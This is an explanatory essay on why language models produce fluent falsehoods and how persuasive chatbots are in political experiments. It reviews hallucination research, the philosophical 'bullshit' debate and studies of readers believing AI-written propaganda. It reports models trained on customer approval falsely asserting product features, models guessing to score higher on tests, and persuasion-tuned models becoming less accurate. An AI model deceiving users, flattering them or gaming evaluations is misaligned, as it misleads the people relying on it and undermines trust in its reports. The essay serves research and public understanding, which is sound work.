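# Persuasive but False AI Text, and Language Models as Political Persuaders

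## The worry and how persuasion is measured

A language model is a program trained first to continue text and then to answer questions and converse. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These models write fluent, confident prose on almost any subject, whether or not the content is true, and one model can hold thousands of conversations at once. Since 2019, people inside and outside the industry have worried about how this affects public debate, and in particular whether a machine could persuade voters more effectively than a politician can. Political scientists have since run experiments to test parts of this worry, the largest with tens of thousands of participants.

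### Why fluent text can be false

Engineers first train a language model on a huge body of text, and the model adjusts itself to get better at predicting the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, this way on 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). To write, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

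Nothing in this process marks a statement as true or false. Large models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model cannot work out a rare, arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, from regularities in the text. The model can still produce a sentence that gives a date, because it has learned what sentences about birthdays look like.

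Researchers call the result a hallucination: a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. They then proved that errors of this kind follow from the statistics of training, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid:

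$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_judge is how often the model's own probabilities would misclassify statements in an even mix of valid and false ones. |V| and |E| count the possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which should be small after the first stage of training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text held no clue to the date, err_judge is about one half, the rate for random guessing, and the bound puts the false share close to 100 per cent for a model that always names a date. A related result is easier to remember. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

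A base model is a language model before post-training, the stage that shapes how it behaves in conversation. OpenAI (2022) described this procedure when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second program to predict those rankings and tuned ChatGPT towards answers that the program scored highly.

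Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also cite work that found signals inside models that predict whether an answer is accurate. So it would be too strong to call a finished chatbot wholly indifferent to truth. But training on rankings rewards whatever the rankers like. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that this stage of training had no "source of truth", and that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Post-training also makes models inclined to agree with the user, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* describes as especially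 dangerous for people who want criticism.

The way developers score models has the same effect. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and only 26 per cent wrong, because it declined about half the questions. The older model still scores higher on accuracy alone. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in Nature in 2026, reports a similar trade-off when a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the reported scores imply that wrong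 answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, while right answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent.

Fluency is therefore poor evidence that an answer is true or that it is false, and a reader with little else to go on will have trouble telling which.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about persuasive AI text tend to run three claims together.

The detection claim is that readers cannot tell false AI text from true AI text. Researchers can test this by showing people both kinds and recording which they believe. The result may well depend on how much people already know about the subject.

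The scale claim is that models can produce such text in quantities no human group could match. This claim is mostly about cost and output, so it could be true even if each message were mediocre. It could also be true but matter little if nobody reads the messages.

One claim is that models persuade better than skilled humans, including politicians. Only an experiment can settle this, by having some people hear from a model and others from a human persuader, then measuring how much each group's views change. The claim could be true even if models say nothing false, since a model might persuade mainly by being well informed.

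Whether readers spot false claims, whether a message changes their opinions, and how much it matters overall are separate questions, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the others. A reader may fail to spot an invented statistic and still keep the same opinion. A message that changes almost nobody's mind may still matter if it reaches enough people cheaply.

### How the worry arose

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model. It listed the uses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and faked social media posts, and argued that such tools lower the cost of disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive. Misinformation is the broader term for false information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. GPT-2 was modest by later standards. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on subjects well covered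 in its training data, such as Brexit, it produced reasonable samples only about half the time.

The company turned the refusal into what it called a staged release. In February it had released a version 8 per cent of the full size, MIT Technology Review reported that year, and larger versions followed while outside institutions studied the full model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's interim findings included partners' research showing that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles, but OpenAI had found no malicious use of the released versions. Five other groups had already replicated the full model, which limited what withholding it could achieve. OpenAI published it that November.

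Meanwhile, critics also complained that language models were unreliable. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote that GPT-2's successor "has no idea what it's talking about". The complaint reached a wide public in November 2022, when Meta released a demo of Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers and meant to summarise research and write encyclopaedia-style articles. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called its output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Meta took the demo down after three days. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, later told VentureBeat that the company wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it" (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023). She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models of the time, and that the gap between what people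 expected and what the research had achieved was too big.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Galactica's withdrawal. OpenAI warned in the launch post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

Two responses to ChatGPT from December 2022 shaped much of the later argument. In *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2022) used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for truth. They asked ChatGPT basic questions about information security and found most of the answers plausible but wrong. The danger, they wrote, is that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". They suspected that this detection claim was becoming true of experts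 as well, and gave the example of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Users posted thousands of incorrect ChatGPT answers that matched the site's style, so experts had to vet them before they could be removed. Within a week, the site banned ChatGPT answers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the same episode as the start of a surge in misinformation. His essay *AI's Jurassic Park moment* gives three reasons: the systems are unreliable, anyone can automate them to produce misinformation at unprecedented scale, and they cost almost nothing to run. Marcus noted that Russian troll farms spent more than a million dollars a month in 2016, whereas a custom-trained model could be bought outright for under $500,000. *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, his adaptation of the essay for Scientific American, gives an example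 from the researcher Shawn Oakley, who asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. ChatGPT made up a study, supposedly from a leading medical journal, that found the COVID-19 vaccine effective in about 2 out of 100 people.

Both pieces describe the text as convincing and unreliable, but they disagree about the scale of the problem. Marcus thought society "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation", while Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the prediction that it would soon overwhelm the web. The cost comparison only partly supports Marcus, because it covers the cost of writing propaganda but not the work of getting people to read it. Neither piece tested a model against a skilled human persuader, so claims about how the two compare need other evidence. Marcus's argument didn't depend on such a test, because the propaganda strategy he feared relies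 on volume and confusion and could work without winning any individual argument.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

That evidence comes from experiments with a fairly standard design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns them to a treatment group, which is exposed to the persuasion, or a control group, which isn't. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

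*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the model and could exchange up to ten. They averaged seven rounds over about nine minutes.

Suppose 400 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Half then discuss it with a chatbot that argues in favour, while the other half, the control group, discuss gardening with the same chatbot.

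| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the charge | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Chatbot discusses gardening | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is 57 − 52 = 5 points. The group that heard the argument moved by 7 points, but the gardening group moved by 2 without hearing one, perhaps because answering the question once made them think about it or because traffic jams were all over the news that day. Because people were assigned at random, the cause should have affected both groups about equally, so the subtraction removes it. Using the rating from before the conversation makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers check whether opponents moved more than supporters.

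Participants who leave partway through can bias the results. If those whom the chatbot annoyed quit early, the ones who remain will look more persuaded than the full group was. In each part of Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, at somewhat uneven rates across conditions. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that none of those who left had changed their minds, and the main results held.

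How to interpret a measured persuasive effect depends on what the control and comparison groups do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, assigned some participants to a chatbot arguing for immigration, some to a video of a human advocate making the same case, and some to a placebo video with no political content. Comparing the chatbot with the placebo gives the effect of the chatbot. Comparing it with the advocate gives some evidence of how chatbots compare with human persuaders, but a gap between the two might come from the speaker, the extra time or the back-and-forth, because the advocate's video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and allowed no replies, while the chatbot conversation could run for more than eight minutes.

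To isolate the effect of the back-and-forth, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a static 200-word message written by the model instead. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than its static message did, or 41 per cent more. The effect was roughly 10 points for conversation and 7 for the static message, and reporting only the percentage would make that gap sound far more dramatic.

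The researchers also varied the model's instructions. In one version, the information prompt, they told the model to persuade by giving facts and evidence. They then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and called this number its information density. A month later they questioned some participants again to measure durability, the share of the effect that remained. For GPT-4o it was between 36 and 42 per cent.

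Participants in these studies were paid to take part through Prolific, a recruitment site. People may not choose to spend nine minutes arguing politics with a chatbot at home, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results.

### Why five points is not five per cent of votes

Researchers often report effects on a 0–100 scale in "percentage points", the unit newspapers also use for election results, but the two are different quantities. A rating on the scale measures how favorably someone feels about a proposal. Because a vote goes one way or the other, a persuasive conversation can shift someone's rating without shifting it far enough to change their vote.

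In each of three invented electorates of ten people, the average rating is 50. Anyone whose rating is above 50 votes yes, and persuasion raises every person's rating by 5 points.

| Electorate | Ratings before | Yes votes before | Yes votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Evenly spread | 8, 18, 28, 38, 48, 53, 62, 72, 82, 91 | 5 | 6 |
| Undecided | 46, 47, 48, 48, 49, 51, 52, 52, 53, 54 | 5 | 10 |

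The same 5-point persuasive effect can leave the yes vote unchanged, or raise it by one voter in ten or by half the electorate. Real effects also vary from person to person. An average of 5 points can mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move, and you can't tell which from the average alone. The effect on the vote also depends on how many people have the conversation and then vote.

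*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot raised support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that a realistic estimate for political advertising is a shift in vote choice of less than one percentage point. We can't conclude from these figures that a chatbot is two or three times as powerful as an advertisement, because the first is a distance along a rating scale and the second is a share of voters.

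## Models compared with human bullshitters

Narayanan and Kapoor called ChatGPT a bullshit generator to describe how it produces text as well as how often that text is wrong. The phrase likens a language model to a person who talks confidently about things he doesn't know, such as a candidate discussing a bill he hasn't read. If the comparison holds, psychologists' findings about such people and their listeners may also apply to chatbots. Philosophers had given "bullshit" an exact meaning decades earlier, and most of the dispute over whether the word fits ChatGPT is about that meaning.

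### The liar and the bullshitter

In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) discusses a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and his friend Fania Pascal. Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, and he answered with disgust that she didn't know how a run-over dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, she offended Wittgenstein because she described her feelings while "not even trying" to get the description right. She wasn't lying, because she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake either.

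A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt, quoted in Batista's *On Bullshit* (2020), writes that the liar and the honest speaker are "playing on opposite sides, so to speak, in the same game". The bullshitter chooses his words for their effect, without checking whether they are true or false. A politician who has seen the plan to close a factory and promises its workers that it will stay open is lying. One who makes the same promise because the crowd wants to hear it, with no idea whether it is true, is bullshitting, even if the factory does stay open.

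Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still fake because of how it was made. A fact-check counts false statements, so it can't by itself show whether the speaker cared about the truth. Bullshit can also be carefully crafted. Frankfurt took his classic cases from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use polling and market research to get every word right. He still thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because people who habitually ignore the facts may lose the ability to attend to them.

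### Does the word fit a machine?

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applies Frankfurt's idea to language models. It argues that ChatGPT produces text without any concern for the truth. Even if ChatGPT has intentions, the one that best fits its design is to produce text like a person's, rather than to tell the truth. True sentences are often likely continuations, so the model will be right more often than chance, but Hicks and his co-authors point out that good human bullshit also contains plenty of truth.

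The three philosophers distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Soft bullshit is text produced with indifference to the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to pass for one who has. The philosophers are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and more cautious in arguing that it produces the hard kind. They argue that developers designed it to seem like someone with beliefs to share, and that if a function that designers select for can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to deceive people about its agenda.

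They also think the choice of word has practical consequences. "Hallucination" suggests that a model misperceives the world and that better inputs might correct it, but the same process produces its right and wrong answers. In their version for general readers, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that people who treat the program as an agent may shift blame away from those who built or used it.

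One objection is that a machine without a mind can't be indifferent to anything. Hicks and his co-authors reply that indifference is just the absence of concern. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, grants this for the sake of argument but argues that the lack of a mind is still a problem, because a bullshitter has to say something, and saying something normally takes an intention. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither tells anyone anything.

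Fisher addresses this problem by looking at a system's procedure instead of its attitudes. In what she calls mindless bullshitting, a system answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Plain next-word prediction fits that description, but a system is not bullshitting in this sense if it checks its draft against outside sources or passes on a statement it has retrieved from a document, even when the source is wrong.

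In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe how the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, though she had no reason to believe this had happened. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers, but Fisher adds that other users could still get the invented story.

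Hicks and his co-authors doubt that such checks change anything fundamental. In their view, a model connected to a database uses the retrieved text to make its answer more convincing, and any gain in accuracy is a side effect. They focus on what the system is for, while Fisher focuses on what it does before it answers. Fisher's approach is more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on an answer, because an outsider can test a checking procedure but not a purpose. But under her generous definition, a model that faithfully copies nonsense from a bad website isn't bullshitting, even though the reader is no better off.

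Another objection is that developers can train models to be accurate. Wyatt's *Output first* presents a version from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan, in which models tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent. The Glasgow argument also applies equally to everything a model writes. Wyatt contrasts a ChatGPT list of five nonexistent philosophy articles with a Claude review of a draft paper that found real flaws its author had missed. If all of a model's output is bullshit, both answers are, but hardly anyone would use the word that way.

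Wyatt prefers to judge the output. He calls a statement bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but advances none of that inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented reading list is bullshit and the useful review isn't. The drawback is that this definition is far from Frankfurt's. It no longer counts a lucky guess as bullshit if the guess helps the inquiry, but it does count an honest expert's irrelevant remark.

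In *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, Routledge (2025) rejects the charge that language models bullshit, arguing that it has implausible implications. Routledge adds that the word does harm in education by making it harder to teach students to use these tools safely. That second point would be worth taking seriously even if Hicks and his co-authors were right about the concept.

The objection from internal signals is different because researchers can test it. As Kalai and colleagues noted, some models carry signals that predict whether an answer is accurate. Researchers can check whether such a model's statements follow those signals.

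### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned that question into a number. Their bullshit index measures how loosely a model's claims are tied to its own estimate of what is true:

$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_{1} - \mu_{0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The calculation starts with the model's "belief" p in each statement, a probability from 0 to 1. The researchers measure it by asking the model a multiple-choice question about the statement and reading off the probability of the answer "true". They then check whether the model asserts or denies the statement to a user. μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it denies. σ_p is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts. These four values give r, the correlation between belief and claim, which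 runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a sales chatbot answers four questions about a television's features. The table gives its belief that the television has each feature, followed by four ways it might answer.

| Feature | Belief | Honest | Lying | Overselling | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | 0.9 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4K picture | 0.8 | yes | no | yes | no |
| OLED screen | 0.2 | no | yes | no | no |
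| Plays 3D films | 0.1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Bullshit index** | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

In the overselling column, the average belief behind a "yes" is 0.6 and the belief behind the single "no" is 0.2. The standard deviation is 0.354 and q is 0.75, so r = (0.4 ÷ 0.354) × 0.433 = 0.49, and the index is 0.51. The liar scores as low as the honest chatbot because the formula ignores the sign of r. This fits Frankfurt's account, in which a consistent liar relies on the truth as much as an honest speaker does.

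Liang and colleagues tested how training on human approval affects the index, using 1,200 scenarios from a simulated online shop. In each scenario, a customer wants a particular feature. The researchers told the chatbot that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

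The index rose by 0.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature for 12 per cent of the products that lacked it, compared with 68 per cent afterwards. When it had no information, the figure rose from 21 to 85 per cent. The ratings also improved, and more than 80 per cent of answers received the top score. The models' beliefs had not deteriorated to the same extent, and the researchers conclude that a model trained this way becomes "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

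This is better evidence of something like Frankfurt's bullshit than any count of errors, because the model had a signal to follow and largely stopped following it. It also weakens the objection from internal signals, since a model's output may not reflect the signal it carries. But the indifference was incomplete, since after training Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature less often for products that lacked it (68 per cent) than for those that had it (98 per cent).

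It is less clear how far the result extends to commercial chatbots, because these models were small and their training rewarded them for pleasing the customer at the moment of sale. On their *Machine Bullshit* project page, the researchers report that misalignment falls drastically if raters see a simulation of the purchase's outcome before giving their rating. So the problem may lie more in rewarding approval given too early than in rewarding approval at all.

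They also computed the index for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o and got 0.952 and 0.987, close to the maximum. Those figures deserve little weight because they come only from scenarios in which the facts were unfavourable, and a correlation is informative only when the data vary. An honest model that gave every flattering claim a low probability, and denied nearly all of them, could score close to 1. The scores also don't match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which the formula would turn into 0.52 and 0.87.

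The researchers also had another language model label misleading styles of answer. After the training, paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, did the most harm to shoppers' choices, nearly twice as much as before. On political prompts, the most common style was weasel words, vague qualifiers that avoid commitment. But human annotators labelling the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another, and a hedge about a contested political question may be ordinary caution.

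### How often current models guess

If bluffing were simply built into language models, they should all do it at a similar rate when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* offers a way to check. The test, from a benchmarking firm, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

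$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In late 2026 the rate among leading models ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis reported the 59 per cent figure in November. Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, it answered 59 per cent wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. Because the formula leaves out right answers, the figure is not the share of all the model's answers that were false.

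The difference is large for a model that knows a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, the model got about 12 per cent of the questions wrong. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that knows little and usually declines to answer.

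| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (estimated) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 15 | 5 | 80 | 6% | 25% |

The cautious model has by far the lower hallucination rate, but when it does answer, it is wrong about twice as often. A low rate is a sign of restraint and doesn't measure how much a model knows, so even very small models can have one. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the current list, at 8 per cent, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest of all in an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, at 1 per cent.

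Calling the wrong answers "guessing" is also partly an interpretation, because the rate counts every wrong answer, including those where the model's own probabilities strongly favoured the mistake. Liang and colleagues would call those honest errors and reserve "bullshit" for answers that depart from the model's beliefs. The benchmark doesn't separate the two.

Even so, a spread from 4 to 59 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models inherently bluff. All these models write by predicting the next word, so the difference must come from something else, most plausibly how their developers trained them. Google's models changed within a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which covered the test's launch in November 2025, reported that Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13 and that hallucination rates remained high. Only four of the 40 models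 then tested scored above zero. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 67 is from a later version of the test, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

Hicks and his co-authors could answer that "I don't know" is also just text that training has made likely, and that a model that declines to answer cares no more about the truth than one that makes up an answer. These figures don't refute that. But if the charge applies equally to both, it no longer helps predict whether a given model will tell you something false.

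Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can be much lower. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 per cent within hours. In the same revision, OpenAI lowered the figure for the model's predecessor from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. These rates can be compared with those from AA-Omniscience only if the questions and the denominator are the same.

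### Why listeners believe it

Frankfurt noticed that people forgive bullshit more readily than lies, but he left readers to work out why. John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, has studied the question for several years. He wrote in *Bullshitting and persuasion* (2021) that very little was still known about the consequences of bullshitting.

Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2022), in *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies*, gave people a persuasive message and a reason to distrust it. Some were told that the message was dishonest, and others that it was bullshit. Those who got the bullshit warning ended up with attitudes closer to the message, both immediately and after a delay. The title slightly overstates this result. The experiment showed that calling a message bullshit makes people less wary of it than calling it a lie does. It didn't test whether text written with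 no regard for the truth persuades better than a well-made lie. If the result holds for chatbots, it is awkward for Hicks and his co-authors, who hoped that the word "bullshit" would make the public more careful.

Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*, ran two studies with 1,017 participants in all. They asked people to explain concepts convincingly, including some that the researchers had made up, and had others rate the explanations. People whose invented explanations were more satisfying tended to score higher on measures of intelligence, and observers judged them to be more intelligent. So a fluent explanation is a real, if imperfect, sign of a capable speaker. Fluency isn't a comparable sign in a language model, because its prose is about equally fluent on subjects where it is reliable and on subjects where it isn't.

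Littrell and colleagues found that people who often bullshit to impress or persuade others are themselves more likely to fall for it.

Part of the explanation is that people tend to treat a statement as true when it is easy to process. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements that a city was in a particular country, printed in colours that stood out well or poorly from the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when the colours made it easy to read. According to a PsyPost article on Petrocelli's more recent experiments, the brain also processes a repeated statement more easily, and people often mistake this ease for truth. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

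The habit is reasonable because familiar statements are more likely to be true. A city is in only one country, for example, so people have usually come across the true statement of where it is more often than any particular false one. Familiarity misleads people when someone deliberately makes a false statement familiar. Knowing the correct answer is only a partial defence. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer.

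Warnings also become less effective over time. According to a research paper excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology, people forget where a claim came from, and whether it was true, faster than they lose the sense of having heard it before. Someone who learns that a chatbot made up a statistic may remember only the statistic some weeks later.

Language models suit these habits well. Their text is easy to read by default, and a campaign could use one to word the same claim a thousand ways. But the experiments measure average shifts in how true a statement seems, and a claim can seem slightly truer without changing anyone's politics.

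The harm bullshit does also depends on whether the reader can check it. University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* gives the example of someone who improvises a remark about a Monet painting. If you look at the painting and see that the remark is right, it no longer matters that the speaker made it up. You can't check a friend's claim to have slept three hours in the same way. Political talk contains both kinds of claim. A voter can weigh an argument about fairness for herself, but she has to look up a statistic or a registration deadline, and chatbots gave wrong answers about voting in 2026.

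### Where the person and the machine differ

Language models resemble human bullshitters most closely in the text they produce, and much less in the resources needed to produce it and the constraints on its author.

Suppose a company charges $15 for every million words its model writes, and a campaign pays a copywriter $30 an hour to produce 600 finished words. A 300-word message then costs less than half a cent from the model and $15 from the copywriter. Even if either price were wrong by a factor of ten, the copywriter would still cost more than 300 times as much. Models are also faster. A person speaks perhaps 150 words a minute to one audience at a time, while a model can write to thousands of people at once and respond to what each has just said.

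The range of subjects a model can argue about may matter more than either. The models in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues argued about 707 political issues, far more than any candidate could prepare for. People can also learn which subjects another person knows little about, so a patient knows to discount a dentist's views on monetary policy. The gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to guess, because they depend on which facts happened to be rare in its training text.

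The reasons people bullshit partly apply to language models too. In a survey of 594 people described by Poynter (2018), Petrocelli found that people bullshitted mainly because they felt obliged to have an opinion, and that this mattered more than how easy it seemed to get away with it. A chatbot is similarly obliged to answer every question, at least when its developers have scored it on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

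The risks that discourage people from bullshitting apply less to models. Someone caught bluffing damages their reputation with people they will meet again, and a politician may lose votes. A model has no reputation to lose, though its developer does, and Meta took Galactica down within three days. But an anonymous propagandist who runs an open model on his own computer has no public reputation to protect, and if the text does harm, it may be hard to say who should be held responsible.

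Human persuaders are also less likely to lie because they wrongly believe the truth is more persuasive. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had people record true and false video messages about news events. The speakers wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. Because of this belief, most speakers who were asked to persuade told the truth, even when they had a financial incentive to lie. When persuasion wasn't the task, most followed the incentive and lied. Training a model to persuade removes this protection, because training rewards whatever works on listeners, whether or not anyone expected it to.

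Models may be easier to correct than human bullshitters. Nobody can retrain a human bullshitter, and shaming one doesn't change the others. A developer who teaches a model to decline when it doesn't know changes millions of conversations at once, and Google's low rates suggest that this can be done in a model people use. Training can also make models less truthful. Liang and colleagues made two models far less truthful by rewarding customer satisfaction, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. How much a model bluffs therefore depends heavily on what its developer rewards, and a campaign that wants votes would not choose the same rewards as a company that wants reliable answers.

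## Experiments on whether people believe false AI text

A false answer from a chatbot does harm mainly when someone believes it. The earliest experiments on whether people believe false AI text used static messages about claims that researchers could mostly check in advance. In later experiments, participants had conversations with the model.

### Fixed texts from GPT-2 and GPT-3

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments with GPT-2, using early access from OpenAI. In the first, about 1,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read a story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Some read the New York Times original, and others read a version that GPT-2 had written from its first sentence or two. People were largely unable to tell AI text from human text, but reading it did little to change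 their views on policy.

According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the researchers discarded GPT-2's least credible stories, including one that digressed into a passage about an Easter cake. The stories that participants read still contained some errors. One explained "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, a sentence that the appendix gives as an example of an obvious mistake.

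In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) collected 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Half came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false tweets. They then asked 697 people to judge which were true.

| Author of the tweets | True tweets judged true | False tweets judged true | Gap |
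|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 72% | 8% | 64 points |
| GPT-3 | 84% | 11% | 73 points |

GPT-3's false tweets fooled people slightly more often than false tweets written by humans, by 3 points. But people believed GPT-3's true tweets much more often than human-written ones, so they were better overall at telling true from false in GPT-3's tweets. They did this without knowing who had written each tweet, since their guesses about authorship were no better than chance. It probably helped that the survey told them to look for false statements, and that many of the false ones were famous myths they would have met before.

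Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested less familiar claims. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall.

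| What people had read | Share agreeing with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Edited prompt, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

The last GPT-3 figure is a little high because the researchers picked the best article by its results in the experiment. Some of the winners probably did well by luck, and a propagandist would have to run a similar test to find them. Even without that selection, one article from an early model, produced with almost no human effort, persuaded nearly as many people as real propaganda did, which is the main result.

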